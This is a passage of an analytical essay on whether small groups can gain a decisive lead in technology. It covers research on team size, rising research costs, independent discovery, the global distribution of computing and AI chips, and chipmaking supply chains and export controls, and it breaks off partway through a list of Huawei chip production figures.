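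Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, that averaging gives obscure references as much weight as famous ones, and that obscure references almost always make a paper look disruptive. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, and one of its references has only 40 citations in total. Even if all 40 come from papers that also cite the new one, the score against that reference is (60 − 40)/100, or +0.2, so it can't be negative. Among 511 papers that won Nobel prizes, the original index classes 107 as developing earlier work, and the new version classes all but one of those as disruptive.

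That is a serious fault in the new version, but it doesn't show that the whole original claim is right. Lin and colleagues compared papers with the same number of references and found that papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most strongly *developing* 5%. This supports the half of the claim about large teams. It doesn't show that small teams produce more of the strongly disruptive papers, which is the half relevant to whether rapid progress can happen in a garage.

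The advantage of small teams is slight in any case. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) compared small and large teams in 320 ways across 108,322 papers with complete reference lists, varying the definition of the index, the years of citations counted and the other factors they allowed for. Small teams came out clearly ahead in 222 comparisons and clearly behind in 38. Of the 60 comparisons they considered most defensible, 58 favoured small teams and none clearly favoured large ones. But going from two authors to seven lowered the score by only about 5% of a standard deviation, a sixth of the gap between an average author and one in the top tenth. They concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally.

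All these researchers also compare groups that would count as small in this dispute. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers, but even a team of six or seven could work in a garage. Author lists also leave out the surrounding organisation. Bardeen and Brattain announced the transistor in a two-author paper, but they worked in a laboratory that employed thousands. The statistics on teams are therefore much better evidence of how many people it takes to have an idea than of how many it takes to support them.

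### The rising cost of ideas

Hanson argued that each generation of chips takes more research than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues later measured the research needed to sustain Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the pay of a skilled worker. By this measure, **keeping up the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s**. They found a similar pattern in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. For the economy, they estimated that the growth produced by a given number of researchers halves about every 13 years.

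This is discouraging for a small group on an established path. A team that could have doubled the number of transistors in two years in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years, assuming only the total amount of work matters. In that time, the rest of the industry would have doubled the number 18 times at its old pace.

The figure is much less informative about someone who starts on a new path, because Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort needed to keep improving things that people already knew how to improve. Most of the easy improvements to aircraft still remained when the Wright brothers began, so two people could make many of them. Byrnes expects something similar of brain-like AI, and statistics about transistors cannot show that he is wrong.

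The rising cost of research does not make a single firm's lead less likely. Someone working in a garage can't hire 18 times as many researchers, but the largest company in an industry might be able to afford it. If smaller rivals give up because they can't, the leader is safer. Some of the extra effort may also be wasted. If 18 companies each did the same research in secret, their total spending would look the same as if the research had become 18 times as hard. A company that had the field to itself could avoid this duplication.

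Research can also remain very worthwhile as ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. This gives a value of about 5 for *r* (returns to research) in the research production function. Researchers achieved steadily less per hour than their predecessors, but a fairly modest increase in total effort still brought society an enormous improvement.

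### Islands and laboratory groups

The statistics so far come from a world in which almost everyone is connected. The Pacific islands before European contact come closer to a test of isolation. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shore-gathering tools that early ethnographers recorded in ten island societies. They chose islands with similar marine environments so that differences in available food would be less likely to explain differences in the tools.

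Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but five to six times as many kinds of tools. If the relationship between these two extremes held generally, a society with 1% of another's population would have about a quarter as many kinds.

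Contact with other islands also seems to have helped, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Tonga traded a good deal and had 55 kinds of tools, whereas Manus, with three-quarters as many people and little contact, had 28. But the Trobriand Islanders, who also had plenty of contact, had only 19.

An experiment can isolate the effect of group size from other differences between societies. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) put volunteers into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each round they chose one to make, and could then look at what the others in their group had done. Larger groups forgot less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills. A group of two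 could lose the net altogether if neither player made one for a while.

Groups sometimes do better, however, when their members are only partly connected. In a later experiment, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six search for better remedies for an imaginary disease by combining ingredients. Groups split into pairs that occasionally exchanged members did better than groups that shared everything. Players who could see everything tended to copy the same early success, while the separate pairs followed different routes and could later combine what they had found. This is perhaps the best experimental support for small independent groups, but the pairs' advantage depended on exchanging members, so it is poor support for a group that breaks away.

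Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected much of this research. They argued that its mathematical models rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as that everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person in the population. They also pointed out that studies of hunter-gatherers generally find no link between population size and the number or complexity of tools. Climate and the risk of going hungry predict both better, since people who could starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make elaborate equipment.

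Henrich, Kline, Boyd, Derex and colleagues replied in the same year that other models reach the same result without the disputed assumptions. They added that hunter-gatherers learn from people well beyond their own band, so the size of the band or tribe is the wrong number to compare with its tools. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because few ethnographers recorded who learned from whom. The island evidence is better here because the sea limited whom people could meet, but it covers only ten societies.

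Even if Kline and Boyd are right, their result only partly applies to a modern firm. A small society without writing can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. A company that cut itself off would still have its files and programs, so it would lose far less knowledge than an island society did.

### Independent discovery

If ideas depend on a shared stock of knowledge, several people should often have the same idea at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. These include oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both isolated in the 1770s, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas thought that once the necessary earlier inventions existed, somebody was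 likely to take the next step.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 cases of simultaneous discovery that he and Elinor Barber had studied. Of these, 179 were made by two people or groups, 51 by three, 17 by four, and a few by as many as nine. Merton suspected that simultaneous discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seemed unique only because others working on them had stopped when they read that somebody else had got there first.

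The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that luck could explain the numbers even if no discovery was inevitable. If many people each have a tiny chance of making a given discovery, and on average one of them succeeds, the standard formula for rare events predicts about 60 discoveries made three times and 15 made four times for every 179 made twice. Merton's counts were close to this, at 51 and 17, although discoveries made five or more times are more common than the formula predicts.

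By the same formula, if ideas had an average of one discoverer each, 37% of the available ideas would have no discoverer in the period, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. About 58% of the discoveries made would therefore have only one discoverer. Even when independent discovery is very common, a group can still find something that nobody else is about to find.

Another problem with lists like these is deciding what counts as the same idea. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, examined a dozen people who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850. He concluded that they had found different parts of it, and that only later readers could see them as a single discovery. A broad definition makes duplicates look more common and leads look shorter.

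*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) avoids this difficulty by studying biologists who work out the structures of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public database, which keeps it confidential until publication. If a second team deposits the same structure before the first team's becomes public, the two must have worked on it independently. The slower teams lost surprisingly little, as they were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations.

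In these races the lead was short and brought the winner only a modest advantage, as Hanson would predict. But the teams were working on well-known problems with standard methods, and everybody knew which proteins were interesting. By contrast, Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and almost nobody noticed until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. A lead of 34 years is possible when others don't think a question is worth asking. Mendel gained nothing from his lead, however, because he couldn't do much with the laws by himself.

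### Averages and one rare event

Nearly all these results describe what usually happens, but the dispute is about something that might happen once. One kind of group can do worse on average and still be more likely to produce an extreme result. Suppose large groups' research projects score 105 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while small groups' projects score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a large group is more likely to reach 110, the two are equally likely to reach 115, and a small group is over a hundred times as likely to reach 150. Someone who only had data on scores up to 110 would wrongly expect large groups to be more likely to reach 150 as well.

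Lone workers show no advantage over teams among the most exceptional successes anyone has measured. Singh and Fleming found fewer breakthroughs among lone inventors, and Wuchty and colleagues found that teams had a larger advantage for papers with a thousand citations than for ordinary ones. This makes it less likely that lone workers have an advantage among even rarer successes. But a paper with a thousand citations is far less exceptional than an invention that lets its owner overtake the world.

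James Evans was one of the three researchers who first reported that small teams are more disruptive. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he advised funders to act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely disconnected projects, since most will fail. That is good advice for someone who can back a thousand projects, but each project still has little chance of success.

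The United States has issued over 12 million patents, and none of them has let a small group leave everyone else behind. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*, which here is one in 4 million. At some 325,000 new patents a year, a chance just under that limit would still produce a breakaway about once every 12 years. The patent record therefore can't rule out a breakaway in the near future, although the lack of one in two centuries suggests that the true chance is low.

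Even this weak limit assumes that the next invention is like the earlier ones. Every inventor in these statistics was a person, so the limit may not hold for programs that can do research by themselves.

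## How computing capacity has spread since the 1940s

A program that can do research needs a computer to run on, so who owns computers will partly decide who gets to use it. In 1951 the world probably had no more than a few dozen electronic computers. Now more than half of all people have a smartphone, but a handful of companies own most of the chips that run the largest AI systems.

### From single machines to rented ones

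Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, built his first computer in his parents' flat in Berlin and finished it in 1938. It ran about one instruction a second. He had a much better machine by 1941, but few people outside Germany heard of it until after the war. So an early computer was built in something like a garage, though Zuse gained almost no lead from it. The American army paid for ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945. It could do about 5,000 additions a second. Only people with work that mattered to the army could use it, and one of its first jobs was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

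By the end of 1951, teams in Britain, the United States, Australia and the Soviet Union had all run electronic computers that stored their own programs. Governments and universities owned nearly all of them. One exception was LEO, which the British tea-shop company J. Lyons built to work out the cost of its baking. Renting began almost as early. ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had no computer in 1950, so it leased one from Zuse.

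Companies began to make computers in quantity during the 1950s. By the usual estimates, the United States had roughly 250 in 1955 and over 5,000 in 1960. IBM made nearly 2,000 of one model, the 650, and its customers had more than 10,000 of a later one, the 1401, by the mid-1960s. People later called these large machines mainframes. IBM often owned the mainframes that banks used. It only leased its machines until an antitrust settlement in 1956 required it to offer them for sale as well. Most people who needed an answer from a mainframe never touched it. They gave an operator a stack of punched cards and came back hours later.

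In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one mainframe at once through typewriter-like terminals. This widened access without changing who owned the machines. Dartmouth College opened its system to ordinary students in 1964. In 1968 the mothers' club of a private school in Seattle spent the proceeds of a rummage sale on a terminal and time on a distant computer. The pupils who used them included Bill Gates and Paul Allen, who later founded Microsoft.

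Minicomputers were small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department to own. Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the PDP-8 in 1965 for about $18,000 and eventually sold some 50,000 machines of that family. Scientists could now use a computer directly for an afternoon and try things that no operator would have scheduled. In 1969 Ken Thompson wrote the first version of Unix, an operating system that influenced most later ones, in a few weeks on a little-used minicomputer. The work needed only modest equipment, but Thompson did it at Bell Labs, one of the world's largest research organisations.

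People who used personal computers usually owned them. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and 51% in 2000. Gartner, a market research company, estimated that the number of personal computers in use worldwide passed one billion in 2008, with 58% of them in rich markets such as the United States, western Europe and Japan. Phones then reached many people who had never owned a computer. In 2023 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile networks, estimated that 4.3 billion people, or 54% of the world's population, owned a smartphone. Phones are less useful to inventors than personal computers, however, because the maker usually limits which programs a phone can run, and much of what people do on their phones is processed on somebody else's computer.

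Those other computers can also be rented. In 2006 Amazon began renting out machines over the internet for ten cents an hour each, which let a start-up use a hundred computers for a day and then stop paying. AI chips can now be rented the same way. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip typically rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At the higher price, ten of them for three weeks would cost about $15,000, so most of the tens of thousands of groups that Byrnes expects to be capable of training a brain-like AI would not need to own the hardware.

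The newest stage is the AI data centre, a building or group of buildings full of such chips. Anyone with an internet connection can send a question to a model running in one. Far fewer people can rent a thousand chips, and only the owner and its largest tenants can use a whole site for one job. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* gives Epoch AI's count for November 2026 as 96 large sites with the combined capacity of 15.8 million H100s.

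### How long countries waited

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt each of 15 technologies after its invention. The average was 45 years. For steam and motor ships it was about 120 years, and for personal computers only about 15.

Few countries recorded when their first personal computer arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. Use of a new technology tends to rise quickly at first and then more slowly. If one country's usage curve looked like another's shifted ten years later, after allowing for differences in income, they concluded that the first country had adopted the technology ten years after the second.

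The comparison probably exaggerates how much faster computers spread. The data end in 2003, so they could not show a lag of much more than 30 years for a technology from the early 1970s, while they could show a lag of almost two centuries for the steamship. But most countries had personal computers by 2003, so much of the improvement is surely real.

A technology can also arrive in a country but reach hardly anyone there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. If a country's only computers are ten machines in a ministry, computing has arrived, but very few people can use it to try out an idea.

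### Counting the world's capacity

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's computing capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by what a typical one could do. The total for general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling about every 18 months. By 2007 it had reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second, or nearly a billion per person.

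The devices that held this capacity changed completely:

| Share of general-purpose computing | 1986 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculators | 41% | almost none |
| Personal computers | 33% | 66% |
| Servers and mainframes | 17% | 3% |
| Game consoles | 9% | 25% |
| Phones and handheld organisers | none | 6% |
| Supercomputers | under 1% | 0.3% |

In 2007, about 97% of the world's computing capacity was in personal computers, game consoles and mobile phones. Offices owned many of the personal computers, but computing was still probably less concentrated then than at any other time.

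Hilbert and López measured what devices could do if they ran all the time, but most home computers sit idle for most of the day. They counted specialised processors separately from general-purpose ones. By 2007 the specialised processors had far more total capacity, nearly all of it in graphics chips. Most people used their graphics chips for games, but AI researchers soon found that the same chips were good at training neural networks. Part of the specialised capacity therefore became the most important computing capacity for AI.

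The TOP500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by their speed on a standard test, which involves solving a very large set of equations. In November 2006, the United States had 309 of these machines and China had 18. In November 2019, CDRinfo reported, China had 227 and the United States had 118, but the American machines were larger and accounted for 37.8% of the list's total performance, compared with 31.9% for China's. By November 2026, the United States had 163 and China again had 18.

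About two hundred Chinese supercomputers have disappeared from the TOP500 list because owners choose whether to submit their machines, and Chinese owners have mostly stopped. In June 2025, China had about 2% of the list's total performance. A year later, a machine in Shenzhen called LineShine entered the list in first place, and TOP500 (2026) confirmed that position in November. By then China's share was 12%, based on the list total of 19.57 × 10¹⁸ operations a second reported in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. LineShine accounts for over nine-tenths of the Chinese figure. The list is poor evidence of China's computing capacity because one organisation's decision to submit a machine can multiply the country's share by six.

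The TOP500 list also omits most of the machines that train AI models, because their owners rarely submit them. Only 27 of the 500 systems in November 2026 were new, the fewest ever, which Tom's Hardware attributed to AI data centres taking most of the hardware.

### Who has the AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares AI chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is the number of 8-bit operations per second its maker says it can do, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. This doesn't account for memory or the connections between chips, so two clusters with the same value may perform quite differently in practice.

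In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI combined customs records from around the world with figures for domestic production. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reported the findings, gives the American share of new capacity as 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

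Customs records are an indirect way to count chips. A processor may cross several borders before it reaches a data centre, and two countries can record the same trade differently. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

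Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimates draw on company disclosures and outside analysts, and cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Coverage is weaker before 2023. The data also leave out export-controlled chips smuggled into China, which would add perhaps 3% to the world total.

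Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, which matters more for the comparison with 2007. If each of the world's 4.3 billion smartphones could do 2 trillion simple operations a second, together they would have about a fifth of the capacity of all the AI chips at the end of 2025. Nobody could train a large model on them, though, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and phones do that far too slowly.

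Ownership of AI supercomputers has shifted quickly towards companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, uses public information on about 500 large AI clusters. Companies owned less than 40% of the clusters' total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The data cover perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and secretive owners are the most likely to be missing. For that reason, the US Federal Reserve (2026), which used a version of the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. The shift probably also affects how fast ideas spread, since a company may keep secret the results that a university would share with everybody.

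Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the University of Oxford used customer information from nine large cloud companies to identify where they offer AI chips. They found data centres with these chips in only 32 countries. Their study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), doesn't cover private clusters, university machines or small local providers, so more countries have some AI chips. It is a reasonable guide to where any customer can rent a lot of them.

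These ways of counting give quite different pictures of the two leading countries:

| What is in the count | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of TOP500 machines | November 2026 | 33% | 4% |
| Performance of TOP500 machines | November 2026 | 38% | 12% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
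| AI compute, by the owner's home country | end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The American figure in the last row is a minimum because it includes only the five largest owners. Epoch AI says the share owned by Chinese companies has been falling. The three AI measures differ by a factor of three for China, partly because each omits different machines, but the United States is far ahead on all of them.

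A single number helps to compare such distributions. If a country's share of the total is *s*, the effective number of countries is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …).

Four countries with a quarter each give N = 4. If one of the four has nearly everything, N is close to 1, even though all four are still on the list. With shares of 72% and 10%, the sum of squares is 0.518 + 0.010 = 0.528, and N is about 1.9. The other 18% hardly affects N, which would fall only to about 1.8 even if two countries shared it.

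For comparison, shares of world economic output give an effective number of roughly nine countries. The TOP500 list had machines from 47 countries and territories in November 2026. Its effective number of countries was 7.4 by machine count, up from about 2.5 twenty years earlier, and between five and six by performance. Ordinary supercomputing has therefore spread out while AI computing has become more concentrated, although the spread of supercomputing is less certain because Chinese machines are missing from the list.

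New AI compute also seems to be growing more concentrated. An American share of 60 to 63% gives an effective number of countries of at least 1.87, however the other countries divide the rest, while a share of 78% gives at most 1.64. By the same formula, if the five largest corporate owners had equal shares of their 71% and everyone else were tiny, the effective number of owners would be ten. Their shares are unequal, so the true number is lower.

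### More for everyone and a wider gap

The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1985, could do 1.9 billion operations a second and cost well over $10 million. The graphics processor in a good recent phone can do about 2 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many, though on less precise numbers. The 500 machines on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, managed about 1.2 trillion combined. On paper, a top gaming card of 2025 can do about 1.6 trillion at the same high precision as those machines, even though gaming cards are slow at such calculations because games don't need them. In absolute terms, anyone with about $2,000 can now have more computing capacity than all the world's leading laboratories had when the list began.

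However, competition depends on relative capacity. The fastest machine on that first list, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, had a theoretical peak of 131 billion operations a second. This was around 2,200 times the peak of the new Pentium chip in an expensive desktop computer, which was about 60 million. The desktop would have needed six years to do one day of the supercomputer's work.

In November 2026 the two largest AI data centres, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had the computing capacity of 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to ITPro, so the larger one had at least half of that. A top gaming card has about two-fifths of the capacity of an H100 by the same measure, so the larger site had at least 2.5 million times the capacity of one card.

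The gap between an individual and the largest owner has grown about a thousandfold since 1993, mainly because the largest owners now spend far more. The largest computer of 1993 cost tens of millions of dollars, and the largest AI sites now cost tens of billions, while individuals and large owners can buy chips of roughly the same quality per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware if the trend continued. The comparison with 1993 somewhat overstates the growth, since a modern data centre often divides its chips among many jobs and customers, whereas the CM-5 was closer to one machine. A tenth of the largest site would still be 250,000 times as powerful as the card.

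Within two years, smaller owners can also gain computing capacity while their share of the total falls. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held from early 2024 to the end of 2025, the stock grew about eightfold. The share held by everyone outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% over the same period, so their AI compute would have grown roughly sixfold.

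### Where chips are, who owns them and who uses them

A government can tax or seize machines on its territory, their owner decides what they do and who may rent them, and a tenant can use them for as long as the contract lasts. Location and ownership can differ widely. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country had. Swiss companies were active in nine elements, but only one took place in Switzerland, while Vietnam had four on its territory and its own companies were active in one.

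The gap between owning chips and using them is at least as large. OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2025 and rented its capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. But Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Together, the three companies were using about a fifth of the world's stock. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI. Large owners also use it for things like search features, and they rent much of it to other customers.

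Estimates of China's computing capacity also depend on whether rented machines are counted. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Two of its writers separately reached nearly the same figure, one by counting supplies and the other by estimating what Chinese models need, but they claimed accuracy only to within a factor of ten. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that about a fifth of China's compute was rented abroad. That month the American government began to require a licence for supplying chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more compute than about 760 H100s provide.

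Small-scale access to computing matters most for where ideas originate. Someone with an idea about AI needs a gaming card or a few rented chips, and it matters little whether those chips are in her own country. The count of 32 countries therefore understates the number of places where an idea could start. Price is probably a bigger obstacle than distance. Renting ten H100s for three weeks costs $15,000, which is about a month's pay for a well-paid engineer in California and more than six years' income for an average Kenyan.

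For **inputs**, ownership and location matter more, because they determine who can refuse access. A group that rents machines needs the consent of their owner and, as the American rule shows, of whatever government controls the supply of chips, but a group that already has its own machines can keep using them. OpenAI could not have replaced 1.7 million H100-equivalents quickly if the companies it rented from had cut off its access. Those companies also depended on OpenAI, which was one of their largest customers.

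The length of a lead depends on how many rivals can get a large amount of compute at short notice, whether they own it or rent it. It therefore depends heavily on the small number of large owners and hardly at all on the spread of phones and gaming cards. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A rival that started with a tenth of the leader's compute and expanded at that rate would take two and a half years to reach the leader's present capacity, and the leader would have expanded in the meantime. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to ten months, even though many of their developers have much less compute than the American leaders. Better methods and others' published results must make up for a good part of the gap in compute.

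## Chip production and export controls as a test of self-sufficiency

No country can make the main chip of a top gaming graphics card on its own. Chipmaking is a useful test of self-sufficiency because people have attempted it at scales ranging from one teenager's garage to an economy of 1.4 billion people.

### A chip factory in a garage

In 2018 Sam Zeloof, a high-school student in New Jersey, made an integrated circuit (several transistors on one piece of silicon) in his family's garage. It was an amplifier with six transistors, and a full production run took him 66 steps and twelve hours, according to Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018). By 2021 he had made a chip with 100 transistors and put twelve copies on one piece of silicon. His *Second IC* compares the total of 1,200 transistors with the 2,200 in Intel's first processor, the 4004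 of 1971.

Sam Zeloof learned mostly from old books and patents because newer books describe processes that need very expensive equipment, IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits* reported. *Student Creates First Homebrew Dual Differential Amplifier IC* says that he bought broken machines on eBay and repaired them. He drew his first circuit with Magic, a free design program from the University of California, Berkeley. Even so, he needed a donated machine to attach gold wires to the chip and an electron microscope to find faults. Electropages' *Sam Zeloof's 1000 transistor DIY chip* (2021) adds that one liquid that chipmakers use costs $8,000 a gallon, and that most suppliers refuse to send small quantities.

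Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, over 170 million times as many as Zeloof's twelve chips combined. The number of transistors is only part of the difficulty, because nearly all of them have to work. Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021) reported that one chip in twelve worked completely in Zeloof's early tests. The 4004 had 22 times as many transistors as one of Zeloof's chips. If faults strike at random, a chip with that many transistors from the same garage would work about once in 12²² attempts, or roughly 5.5 × 10²³.

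Zeloof was about fifty years behind Intel, but he went from six transistors to 1,200 in three years. At the industry's usual pace of one doubling every two years, that would have taken about 15 years. He could go that fast because other people had already worked out the methods and thrown away equipment he could use.

### What a leading chip needs

Nvidia designs its chips in California, using software that comes mostly from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a German one, Siemens. When the American government restricted sales of this software to China from May to July 2025, Chinese designers had no equally good replacement for the most advanced work.

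The factory then uses light to print the design on silicon, a step called *lithography*. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Each costs around $250 million and weighs 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

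ASML depends on other companies for the parts that make this possible. A laser from the German company Trumpf hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 °C that gives off the light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. The mirrors come from Carl Zeiss in Germany and take months to make. The idea also came from abroad. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita produced the first images with this kind of light in the 1980s, and American government laboratories did much of the early research.

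ASML built a prototype EUV lithography machine in 2001, but factories did not sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. In the meantime, Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that had once dominated lithography, gave up on EUV. Seven years later ASML still has no competitor in EUV, which makes it one of the best examples of a single firm with a long lead. A rival would need ASML's knowledge and suppliers comparable to Zeiss and Trumpf. Yet ASML has not used its position to outgrow the rest of the economy, or even the rest of the chip industry. It sells the machines to chipmakers, and much of the benefit goes to them and their customers.

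Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make Nvidia's chips. Its advantage lies largely in *yield*, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random on the silicon, the yield is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 mm² work. On the same production line, only 12% of 800 mm² chips would work, and this is close to the largest size that a factory can print in one piece. AI chips are usually large, so a factory that is good enough for phones may be hopeless for AI.

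An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a stack of several memory chips. Most of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Finally, a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor through a sheet of silicon with thousands of tiny wires.

The shares below come from Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). The analysis is unsigned, so they are best treated as rough.

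| Step | Where | Leading companies' or country's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | about 61% of revenue |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | 100% |
| Light-sensitive coatings | Japan | over 90% |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | about 88% |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | about 75% |

### The price of doing everything at home

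In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that supplying each major region entirely with its own chips would require at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The association's members sell a lot of chips to China, so they had good reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. But a dollar figure may be too optimistic, since it implies that any region could master every step of production if it spent enough.

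China is a more recent test of self-sufficiency. It has invested over $150 billion in chips since 2015, but Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) reports that the country's success has largely been in less valuable steps such as assembly and packaging. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a new Chinese state investment fund worth about $138 billion, although it also covers technologies other than chips. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China is trying to carry out nearly every major part of chipmaking domestically.

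### Export controls as an experiment

The American government has cut China off from advanced chipmaking in stages, creating something close to a natural experiment. In 2018 it began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML has never sold one there. In 2019 it stopped American companies from supplying Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, without a licence. In 2020 it forced TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. It banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022, and of high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2024.

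In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei introduced the Ascend 910, which it rated at 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's best chip at the time performed 125 trillion. In 2026, Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. On paper, Huawei went from leading Nvidia to trailing it by four years within seven years. Huawei's 2019 lead was somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because Nvidia had much better software and released a faster chip the next year.

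Quantity is a bigger problem than quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are several times as powerful, so the estimated totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the favourable end of the estimate's range.

Much of this output also depends on foreign parts. Someone who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the ban took effect. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production is:

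- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories could supply;
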